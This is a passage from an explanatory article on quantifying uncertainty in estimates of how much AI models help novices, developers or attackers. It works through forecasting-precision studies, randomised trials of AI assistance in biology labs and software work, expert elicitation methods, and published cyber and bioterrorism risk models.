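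Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside each word, and to let authors use a narrower range where the data support it. "Likely" might mean 60% to 85% by default, for example, but 65% to 75% for a particular finding. The same format would suit uplift, since "some uplift (5 to 15 percentage points)" takes little more space than "some uplift" and the next analyst doesn't have to guess how much was meant.

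### What vague words cost

Vague words can also leave out information that the writer had. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

Many intelligence analysts have preferred words to numbers, arguing that precise probabilities would bias analysts or decision makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) observe in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that researchers had rarely tested such claims. Some also object that the extra detail is meaningless. Lowenthal, in a leading intelligence textbook, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction.

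Friedman and colleagues tested this second objection with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament on world politics. The 380 questions covered subjects such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. Each forecast's score was the square of its distance from the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60%, for example, scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The researchers then moved each forecast to the midpoint of its band on a coarser scale and calculated how much worse the scores became.

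| Coarser scale | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven likelihood bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as when a report says only "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the 2% of participants who did best each year. Their losses in accuracy look large partly because their original errors were so small. A 98% forecast that comes true has an error score of 0.0004. With only two bands, that forecast moves to 75%, the midpoint of the upper band, and its score rises to 0.0625. Everyone lost some accuracy, including untrained people working alone, whose errors rose by 15% with two bands. Precision tended to be more useful in forecasts by people who had training or worked in teams, while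 education and numeracy made little difference.

This is strong evidence against writing only "we judge that", but much weaker evidence against a well-designed scale, since using ODNI's bands reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. However, the calculation assumes that readers convert each term to the middle of its official band. Budescu's participants did not, so using words probably reduces accuracy more in practice than these figures suggest.

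The average also provides little information about very small probabilities, which matter most for catastrophic risk. In the bioterrorism example, AI raised the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both figures are below ODNI's lowest band and "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so neither scale would show the sixfold increase. The increase would also barely affect scores under the tournament's scoring rule.

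### Does this apply to questions that never resolve?

Every question in the tournament had an answer that judges could record, on average 76 days after the forecast. An uplift estimate may never be resolved this way, because nobody can observe how likely an attacker would have been to succeed without a particular model. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that their data can't show how precision affects forecasts several years ahead.

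The lack of known outcomes matters because the benefit of precision depended heavily on who was forecasting. The organisers could identify superforecasters from their results. Without results, a reader cannot tell whether an uplift estimate of 27 points comes from someone who can distinguish it from 30, or from someone who would have said 40 on another day. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* discusses how to find where further digits become noise, but the method requires forecasts with known outcomes. An analyst's record on related questions with known outcomes would help, though good judgement about elections might not extend to laboratory work.

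Friedman and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction from the analyst with three reports. They started with people's own numbers and showed that coarsening them lost information. Someone who starts with another person's adjective can't recover that information by choosing a number. The findings support asking the people who write uplift reports for figures, but not turning a report's "some" into 25.

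Forecasting research does not justify using decimals. By a deliberately conservative test, superforecasters could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability on average, which would make each level roughly 9 percentage points wide. A figure of 31.7% implies a scale with about a thousand levels. When participants could choose any whole percentage, about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of 5.

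### Why exact figures persuade

An unnecessary decimal may mislead readers, because there is evidence that people take exact figures as a sign of knowledge. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed people numerical answers from others, some exact, such as "2,611 miles", and some round, such as "2,600 miles". InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that participants judged the people who gave exact answers to be more confident. In a second experiment, 163 participants guessed the prices of items after seeing suggestions such as $60 or $63, and then chose whose advice they wanted in later rounds. They preferred the advisers who had given more exact figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that such preferences follow apparent confidence, not actual expertise.

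People have some reason to prefer precise estimates. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people who gave more significant figures tended to be both more accurate and more confident, and that the number of figures gave information beyond people's own confidence ratings. False precision misleads because real precision is usually informative. When an analyst reports 31.7 only because a spreadsheet produced it, the figure suggests knowledge the analyst doesn't have.

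Zhang and Schwarz (2013) add that exact wording stops influencing people when they doubt that the speaker is cooperative, competent or trustworthy. If so, false precision should do the most harm in reports from organisations that readers trust. This is an inference from experiments on ordinary quantities, and policymakers may respond differently to an exact uplift figure.

### A safer way to convert the words

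The analyst with three reports can avoid most of these problems with a few extra steps.

1. **Keep the original wording beside every number derived from it.** The record should include the people, baseline and task that the author had in mind, and whether the phrase describes size, likelihood or confidence. Anyone who disagrees with the conversion can then redo it.
2. **Write down every number that the wording could fairly mean.** It is best to do this before calculating the result, so that a convenient answer doesn't influence the choice. The report's own definitions and data come first, if it has any. "No significant uplift" should not become zero, because the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Researchers who score vaguely worded forecasts have a similar task, and *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* deals with how to infer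 probabilities from the text. If several people convert the words separately, the differences between them give some idea of how wide the range should be.
3. **Ask the author where possible.** Suppose the author of the second report replies that "some" meant 10 to 20 points. The average of the three ranges shrinks from 12–47 points to 14–40. One email has removed about a quarter of the range's width, which no amount of averaging could have done.
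4. **Carry both ends through each later calculation.** If the analyst reduces the range to its midpoint before combining it with anything else, the final figure will look more certain than the reports allow. The loss is greater when the next step multiplies several estimates together.
5. **Round once, at the end.** Rounding outwards, so as not to exclude values that the calculation allows, turns 14–40 into "roughly 10 to 40 points".

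The analyst invented the ends of these ranges, just as he or she invented the 10, 25 and 60, and the ranges have no stated probability of containing the truth until somebody supplies one. But ranges let a reader see the assumption and challenge it. If the first report's author says that "mild" could have meant 1 point, the analyst can move the low end, and everyone can see whether the conclusion changes.

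Sometimes it is better not to average. If "mild" describes laboratory work and "substantial" describes written planning, the average does not describe the uplift on either task. Two separate ranges, each with its original wording, would be more useful to someone deciding which safeguards the model needs.

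## Reading a range from a controlled trial

A controlled trial produces a range, so an analyst whose estimate comes from one doesn't have to guess what an adjective meant. That range depends on random assignment.

If novices could choose whether to use a model, those who chose it might be keener, or better at finding help of any kind, and their success would partly reflect that. A larger sample would not fix this, because the same kinds of people would still choose the model. When researchers assign the model at random, the two groups differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Statisticians can calculate how big such chance differences usually are in groups of a given size, and they use that calculation to set the interval.

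A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true average effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the same trial. For most purposes, a reader can treat the interval as the set of effects that the data do not clearly rule out, with values near the middle fitting the data better than values near the ends. The true effect does not necessarily have a 95% probability of lying inside a particular interval, because that probability also depends on what people knew before the trial.

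The calculation assumes that participants followed the rules, that the researchers measured the outcome correctly, and that no results are missing for reasons connected with the AI. It also leaves out transfer uncertainty.

### Nine successes among 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, describes the largest public trial of AI uplift in a physical biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

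Random assignment left some differences between the groups. Twelve people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the internet group. The interval allows for such imbalances because they arise by chance.

The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 5.2 ÷ 6.6, or 0.79, so the novices with AI did slightly worse.

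A common approximation for the interval uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.24. Its standard error is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or 0.65. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −1.51 and 1.04, which convert back to ratios of 0.22 and 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. Under both methods, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its level without AI or more than doubling it. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points.

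Almost all of the standard error comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5, the reciprocals of the numbers of successes. The number of participants hardly matters. If ten times as many people had taken part and still only nine had succeeded, the interval for the ratio would be just as wide. With so few successes, one or two people can also change the direction of the result. If two more novices in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

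### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The researchers report no significant difference (P = 0.76). If AI made no difference, a trial like this would still produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The main outcome therefore provides no evidence of uplift, but little evidence against a moderate uplift either, since a doubling of the success rate is well inside the interval.

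The trial was also unlikely to detect such an effect. The researchers later calculated that it had about a 36% chance of finding a significant result if AI doubled the odds of success, and about a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a significant result. Many experts had also predicted a larger effect than the trial found, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, which ran the trial. If the success rate is instead 6.6% without AI and double that with it, the same calculation gives about 350 people per group.

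The result is still useful for ruling out large effects. A rise from 6.6% to 40%, about sixfold, would be far outside the interval. A safety report could fairly say that mid-2025 models probably did not triple novices' success within eight weeks, but not that they gave no uplift.

### Several estimates from the same trial

The main outcome is only one of the figures that a reader might quote from this trial.

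| Outcome and analysis | Ratio, AI to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, simple counts | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Core sequence, model that pools all tasks | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A "typical" further task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 1.25 | 0.97–1.60 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 1.28 | 1.02–1.60 |

The intervals in the last two rows use the approximation from the worked example. They differ because 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis keeps these people in their original groups and treats them as not having completed the tasks. Excluding them could bias the comparison. If bad advice from the models had led weaker novices to quit, the remaining AI users would have been a stronger group than the internet users, and AI would have looked more helpful than it was.

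For growing cells, the P value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among regular attenders. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the second result is significant, although the ratios and intervals are almost the same. A reader who saw only "significant" and "not significant" would think the two results conflicted. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

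The pooled estimates come from a Bayesian model that the researchers fitted after seeing the data. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results on tasks that many people completed help estimate AI's effect on tasks that few completed. Because the novices with AI did better on four of the five tasks, the estimate for the core sequence rises from 0.79 to 1.32. The intervals in those two rows are credible intervals, which do have a 95% probability of containing the true value, but only if one accepts the model and its starting assumptions. Under the same assumptions, the probability of any uplift is about 78% for the core sequence and 86% for a typical further task.

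Whether to trust the pooled figures depends mainly on whether help with one task is good evidence of help with another. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. There is also reason to doubt the pooled figures because the AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for another of the core tasks. Anyone who quotes "1.4-fold uplift" should at least add that it describes a hypothetical single task, not the whole sequence, and that the interval includes the possibility of no uplift.

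Novices with AI also tended to get further before failing. Their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must already have passed the earlier ones. When the researchers analysed the tasks one at a time, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%. Novices with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those without it. Some uplift in speed is therefore fairly likely, even though the main outcome did not show it.

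All these figures measure the effect of access to AI, whether or not people used it. Some novices in the AI group barely used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (pieces of text). Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, but the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

### A clearer effect on a more distant outcome

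The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues had a much clearer result, with a ratio of 4.16 and an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is above 1, so there is little doubt that AI helped these novices answer these questions.

The 4.16 reported by Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio, although they describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. If the baseline was exactly 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI, or an increase of 2.4-fold to 5.3-fold. The 4.16 is therefore not directly comparable with the laboratory trial's 0.79, which is in a different unit.

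The assignment was only partly random. Researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants who worked on coding and other long tasks. Ten others, who had no science or engineering background, answered the roughly 200 shorter questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. Alternating controls for differences between people, but a fixed order gives less protection than a random one. Asking ten people more questions improves the estimate of how AI affects those ten, but doesn't make them more representative of novices in general.

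The size of the effect also varied widely between tasks. On a test about human pathogens, the average score was 0.10 without AI and 0.41 with it. On a long virology exercise, the average was 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. All participants in that exercise received the most important research paper at the start, which probably left less for AI to add.

Novices in both studies could use models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models probably does not explain the contrast. Completing laboratory work is closer to carrying out an attack than answering a question correctly is, so the computer-based result is less relevant despite its tighter interval.

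### Developers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI use, with equal probability, for nearly all of the tasks. Since every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between them largely cancelled out.

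The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The gap between the simple averages was 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, according to estimates the developers made before the coin flips. The researchers used these estimates to adjust the result.

The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

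These developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They could tell a long task from a short one, but still got the direction of AI's effect wrong. This makes sense, because they learned how long each task took but never saw how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. That missing comparison is a serious problem for any company that estimates research uplift by asking its staff how much time AI saves them.

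The novices in the computer-based study misjudged their own accuracy too. When they said they were 100% confident in their answers, they scored about 0.45 with AI and 0.35 without.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the 19% figure to other settings. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had over a million lines of code on average, and the AI tools were those of early 2025. AI might have saved time on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

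### When people refuse to work without AI

METR, which had run the first trial, started a second in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The table below shows the results of both trials as changes in time and as changes in output per hour calculated from them.

| Trial | Change in time per task | Interval | Equivalent change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
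| Later trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that some people reported the second row as an "18% productivity boost". That description leaves out the interval, which includes a slowdown. It also presents an 18% time saving as an 18% increase in output, but someone who needs only 82% of the time can do 22% more in an hour.

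More seriously, METR does not consider the later data reliable. An increasing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was likely to save the most time.

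Developers' choice of which tasks to submit does not bias the comparison between those tasks, because the random assignment came afterwards. The estimates can be fair for those tasks and still be too low for the developers' work as a whole. Dropping tasks after the assignment is a more serious problem. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks made working without AI look faster than it was.

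Developers who used several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, since they often worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks the results probably underestimate the time saved, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown since early 2025. It has considered randomly assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody could then withhold tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but even more people might refuse to take part.

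In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing work might matter. Across the whole sample, AI cut the time taken by about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. TFD then supposed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI's effects on them were near the high end of those in the data, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. TFD chose these values to favour a large saving and does not offer this figure as a best guess. The figure also assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most favourable observed ones. A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without would be far outside that range.

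Estimates without a control group can be higher still. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, although others at METR disagree. A doubling would mean a 50% time saving, which is outside both intervals from the later trial. Both results could be right, because Kwa's estimate covers different people, newer tools and total output. But he has no control group to test his assumption that the extra code is as good as the old code and no more verbose.

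### Worst-case bounds for missing results

An analyst can calculate how much the missing values could change the answer rather than guess them. The analyst sets these values as low as they could plausibly be, then as high, and reports both results as worst-case bounds. The economist Charles Manski is known for this approach.

In a hypothetical trial, developers submit two-thirds of their work, and AI reduces the time that work takes by 10%. They withhold the other third, on which AI could reduce the time by 0% to 60%.

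- **Lowest overall saving:** ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 0% = 7%
- **Highest overall saving:** ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 60% = 27%

The range is therefore 7% to 27%, and the trial's figure of 10% is close to the bottom. The range is 20 points wide because the analyst knows only that the saving on a third of the work is within a 60-point span. Collecting more of the tasks that developers are already willing to submit would not narrow the range, but persuading them to submit half of the withheld work would halve it.

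The shares should be measured in working time, not number of tasks. If the withheld third of tasks would take up half of the developers' hours without AI, the range becomes 5% to 35%. Sampling error also widens the range. If the interval for the submitted work is 2% to 18%, the original range of 7% to 27% becomes about 1% to 32%.

The limits of 0% and 60% are assumptions too. AI can't save more than all of the time, so an analyst who wanted to assume nothing about the top end would use 100%, and the overall saving could be as high as 40%. The bottom end has no natural limit, because AI could make a task take any amount longer. The saving on the withheld tasks could be below 0% even though developers withheld them because they expected AI to help, since the developers in the first trial also expected AI to help and it slowed them down. If AI could make the withheld tasks take 20% longer, the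 overall saving could be nothing.

Applying this to METR's later trial also requires assuming what share of the work was missing, because the figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld something. With TFD's 6% saving and the same limits of 0% and 60%, the overall saving would be between 4% and 24% if a third of the work was missing, and between 3% and 33% if half was. TFD's rough figure of 20% falls within both ranges.

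Success rates are easier to bound because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. In the laboratory trial, 13 people with AI and 12 without it left early or missed too many sessions. Depending on how many of them would have succeeded if they had completed the trial, the difference between the success rates could be anything from about −17 to +15 percentage points. The extremes assume that everyone who didn't complete the trial in one group would have succeeded and nobody in the other, which is hard to believe when only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. If at most a fifth of the non-completers in each group would have succeeded, the range shrinks to about −5 to +2 points, narrower than the −9 to +6 points that sampling error alone allows.

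## Building a range from expert judgement

Worst-case bounds for a trial still apply only to volunteers using existing models. An analyst who needs a range for a hostile group, or for a model due next year, usually has to ask experts. This is easy to do badly. If a developer asks five experts in a meeting how much uplift its model gives, the first to speak will influence the rest, each may understand "uplift" differently, and nobody will learn how sure each one is.

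### The IDEA protocol

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts. One fairly simple version is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2017). They wrote the guide for conservation scientists, but researchers have also used the protocol in engineering and in forecasting world politics.

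The first step is to write a question that everyone will read the same way. For the harmless virus in the earlier examples, the question might be, "Out of 100 adults who have passed one college biology course, how many more would grow the virus within six months if this model were added to their textbooks and search engine?" Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for a number out of 100 where possible, because people interpret it more consistently than a percentage or a ratio.

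Each expert then works alone and gives four answers, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible number
2. the highest plausible number
3. a best guess
4. how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two numbers.

People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they choose the ends of the range. Starting with the ends makes them consider what could make the uplift very small or very large. Asking for "plausible" ends discourages useless limits such as 0 and 100. Confidence starts at 50% because an expert who says 40% is claiming that the truth probably lies outside their range, which is rarely what they believe. For the probability of a single event, such as an epidemic in a given year, the protocol leaves out the fourth question because experts would have to say how sure they are of a probability.

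After this first round, a facilitator shows the experts one another's answers and leads a discussion, which doesn't have to end in agreement. The discussion should reveal whether they understood the question differently (one may have assumed that the novices could ask a friend who works in a laboratory) and let them share evidence that only some of them had. Hemming and colleagues also advise withholding background data until this stage, since experts who see a figure too early may stay close to it. Everyone then answers again in private, and an analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

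Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers almost always did better than individuals' answers, and discussion improved both. Earlier studies in many fields had found that experience and reputation were poor guides to who would estimate well, which is a reason to recruit a varied group instead of the most eminent person available. The reef study is good evidence for the procedure but weaker evidence for any particular uplift range, because reef scientists regularly get to check their estimates against measurements and uplift experts rarely find out whether they were right.

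### Putting every range at the same confidence level

Letting experts choose their own confidence level seems to reduce overconfidence, but it makes their ranges hard to compare. Suppose two experts say that the model would help between 1 and 7 more novices out of 100, with a best guess of 3. One is 90% sure of this range and the other only 60% sure. Averaging the two ranges as they stand would hide this difference in certainty.

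The analyst therefore has to convert both ranges to a common confidence level, such as 90%. A simple method is to stretch each side of the range in proportion to the confidence levels. Converting the second expert's range from 60% to 90% multiplies each side by 1.5, so the low end moves from 2 below the best guess to 3 below, and the high end moves from 4 above to 6 above. The resulting 90% range is 0 to 9 novices.

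This assumes that confidence grows steadily as the range gets wider, which is unlikely because values far from the best guess are usually less probable than values near it. If the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the multiplier is about 1.95 and the range becomes −1 to 11. Uplift can be negative, since a model could mislead more novices than it helps, but the same method could produce a success rate below zero, which is impossible. Converting an answer of 100% confidence is harder still, because no finite range covers all of a bell curve.

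The safest approach is to show experts their converted ranges and ask whether they still agree. An analyst who can't do this should at least publish the original answers so that others can try a different conversion.

### Averaging the ends or pooling the distributions

Once the ranges are comparable, there are two common ways to combine them, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose one expert's 90% range for the uplift is 1 to 3 percentage points and another's is 10 to 20.

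Averaging the low ends and the high ends gives 5.5 to 11.5 points. The first expert thinks almost all of that range is practically impossible, and the second expects the true value to be above most of it. The averaged range is also narrower than the second expert's range, even though the two experts disagree completely.

The other method is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and pool the distributions. This is like repeatedly choosing an expert at random and drawing a value from that expert's distribution. With bell-shaped distributions, the pooled 90% range runs from about 1 to 19 points, which reflects the disagreement. But the range doesn't show that hardly any of the pooled probability lies between 3 and 10 points. Neither expert considers the average, 8.5 points, likely. When experts are this divided, it is better to report both views and find out why they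 differ. They may have read the question differently.

If experts largely agree, the two methods give similar ranges. As disagreement grows, the pooled range widens, while the averaged range depends only on the average low end and the average high end. Using the median of each end instead of the mean reduces the influence of one extreme expert but still hides disagreement.

Pooling can make a range too wide if each expert's range is wide enough. Experts' ranges are more often too narrow, so this is usually a smaller risk than hiding a disagreement, and pooling is the better default for a safety decision. Pooling normally weights every expert equally, though an analyst with records of past performance could give more weight to the better estimators.

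### Multiplying ranges along a chain

Most risk estimates multiply several uncertain factors. Suppose an expert thinks AI will double the number of people who try to grow the virus, double the number of attempts each makes, and double the chance that an attempt succeeds. For each factor, the expert's 90% range runs from 1, meaning no change, to 4. The central estimate is 2 × 2 × 2, an eightfold increase in successes.

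Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together gives a range of 1 to 64. If the errors in the three factors are unrelated, this is far too wide for a 90% range, because it would contain the truth more than 99% of the time. Each factor has a 5% chance of being below its low end, so the chance of all three being that low is only 1 in 8,000.

Analysts usually calculate the range with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each factor's distribution, multiplies the three values, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The analyst then discards the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the results. The simulation can also account for factors that rise and fall together. The figures below assume each distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

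| Relationship between the three factors | 90% range for the increase | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2.4-fold to 27-fold | 10-fold |
| Partly related (correlation of 0.5 between each pair) | 1.5-fold to 44-fold | 14-fold |
| Completely related | 1-fold to 64-fold | 18-fold |

The average rises with the correlation because cases where all three factors are high raise it more than cases where all three are low reduce it. Ignoring a correlation therefore makes the estimate of expected harm too low and the range too narrow.

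The three factors in an uplift estimate are likely to be correlated. If the model is more capable than the expert thought, all three will probably be higher than estimated, and people may be keener to try something that has become easier. Few analysts will know how strong the correlation is, but they can run the simulation with several values and show how much the result changes.

Multiplying best guesses can also mislead, because experts tend to give the most likely value, which is below the average when the range extends further above that value than below it. Here, the most likely value for each factor is about 1.7, and multiplying the three gives a 4.7-fold increase. This is less than half the average increase, even when the factors are unrelated.

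### Nine experts and one type of cyberattack

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, combined these methods in the nine cyber risk models it published in December 2025. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Those nine estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

The experts had to estimate how factors such as the number of attackers would change if criminals had an AI system of a given ability. The researchers defined that ability by the hardest task the system could complete on a standard cybersecurity test. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give 50 sets of answers, with reasons, in each of two rounds. Skilled forecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. The process took weeks or months. The researchers left out the uplift for any factor that already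 had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

The researchers made the estimates for a world without AI from historical data and had a specialist review them. To test this kind of review, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). This is mildly reassuring, though the test involved one person and gives little evidence about whether reviewers would notice smaller errors.

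The researchers then fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, treating the best guess as the most likely value. For probabilities, they used distributions limited to between 0% and 100%. Each run of the simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and calculated the total risk. This pools the experts' answers instead of averaging their ranges, and a run never combines one expert's high estimate of the number of attackers with another's low estimate of damage.

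The simulation does not fully account for correlation, however. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although more people would presumably attack if attacks succeeded more often. They also asked experts about uncertainty in average values, which probably misses some of the rare, very costly attacks. Both simplifications tend to make the estimated risk too low.

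### What the experts' ranges showed

An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less sure, and so to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine experts did this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean an expert's ranges always got wider as the distance grew, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

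For at least one expert, therefore, the width of the ranges was almost unrelated to how much the estimates differed from the other experts'. That expert could have been overconfident, but may also have known something the others did not. The correlation compares the experts only with one another, and all nine could be far from the truth.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities, but not about probabilities, grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Part of the reason may be that probabilities can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit, so close agreement on probabilities doesn't necessarily mean the experts knew more about them. The larger disagreements about quantities suggest that further research would be most useful there.

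Some answers look like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the figure without AI and gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. A facilitator could have asked both experts whether they meant their answers.

### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. This let them collect thousands of estimates that human experts would not have had time to give. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

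Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply along the chain, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

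The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges and agreed more with one another. Murray and colleagues suggest that the five characters may have been too similar. That seems likely, since one AI model produced all five, and any error in that model's information about cybercrime would probably appear in every set of answers. The five sets should therefore not count as five separate opinions. A second round of estimates, which usually helps human groups, made no significant difference.

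Narrow ranges can also distort the average. Suppose the best guess for the number of successful attacks in a year is 2, with limits of 1 and 20. The researchers' formula for the average adds the two limits to four times the best guess and divides by six, which gives 4.8 attacks. If a simulated expert gives the same best guess but sets the limits at 1 and 4, the average falls to 2.2, which makes the risk seem less than half as large.

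Something like this happened in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by highly capable states. The models showed current AI reducing the risk in both, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools could hinder the attackers. But the experts had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges for the world without AI with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they think the results could help show which risks deserve attention first. Even this use is doubtful for the eight scenarios without human estimates, because an error that can turn an increase into a decrease can also change the order of the risks.

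### From 10 percentage points to an annual risk

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, built the risk model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The model multiplies six factors: how many people have a relevant education and enough money, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He estimated most of these separately for biology PhDs, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else.

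In his main scenario, AI raises the share of graduates with the laboratory skills by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. AI must also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges would rate as satisfactory, so the 10-point increase alone does not determine the resulting risk.

In Righetti's model, the number of people capable of making a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not biology PhDs, and Righetti assumed they are much less likely to try. He also assumed that people outside the PhD group would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI could help. Without that second assumption, his central values would give about a four- to fivefold increase in risk. A laboratory trial could not test this assumption, because it concerns how many people want to cause an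 epidemic.

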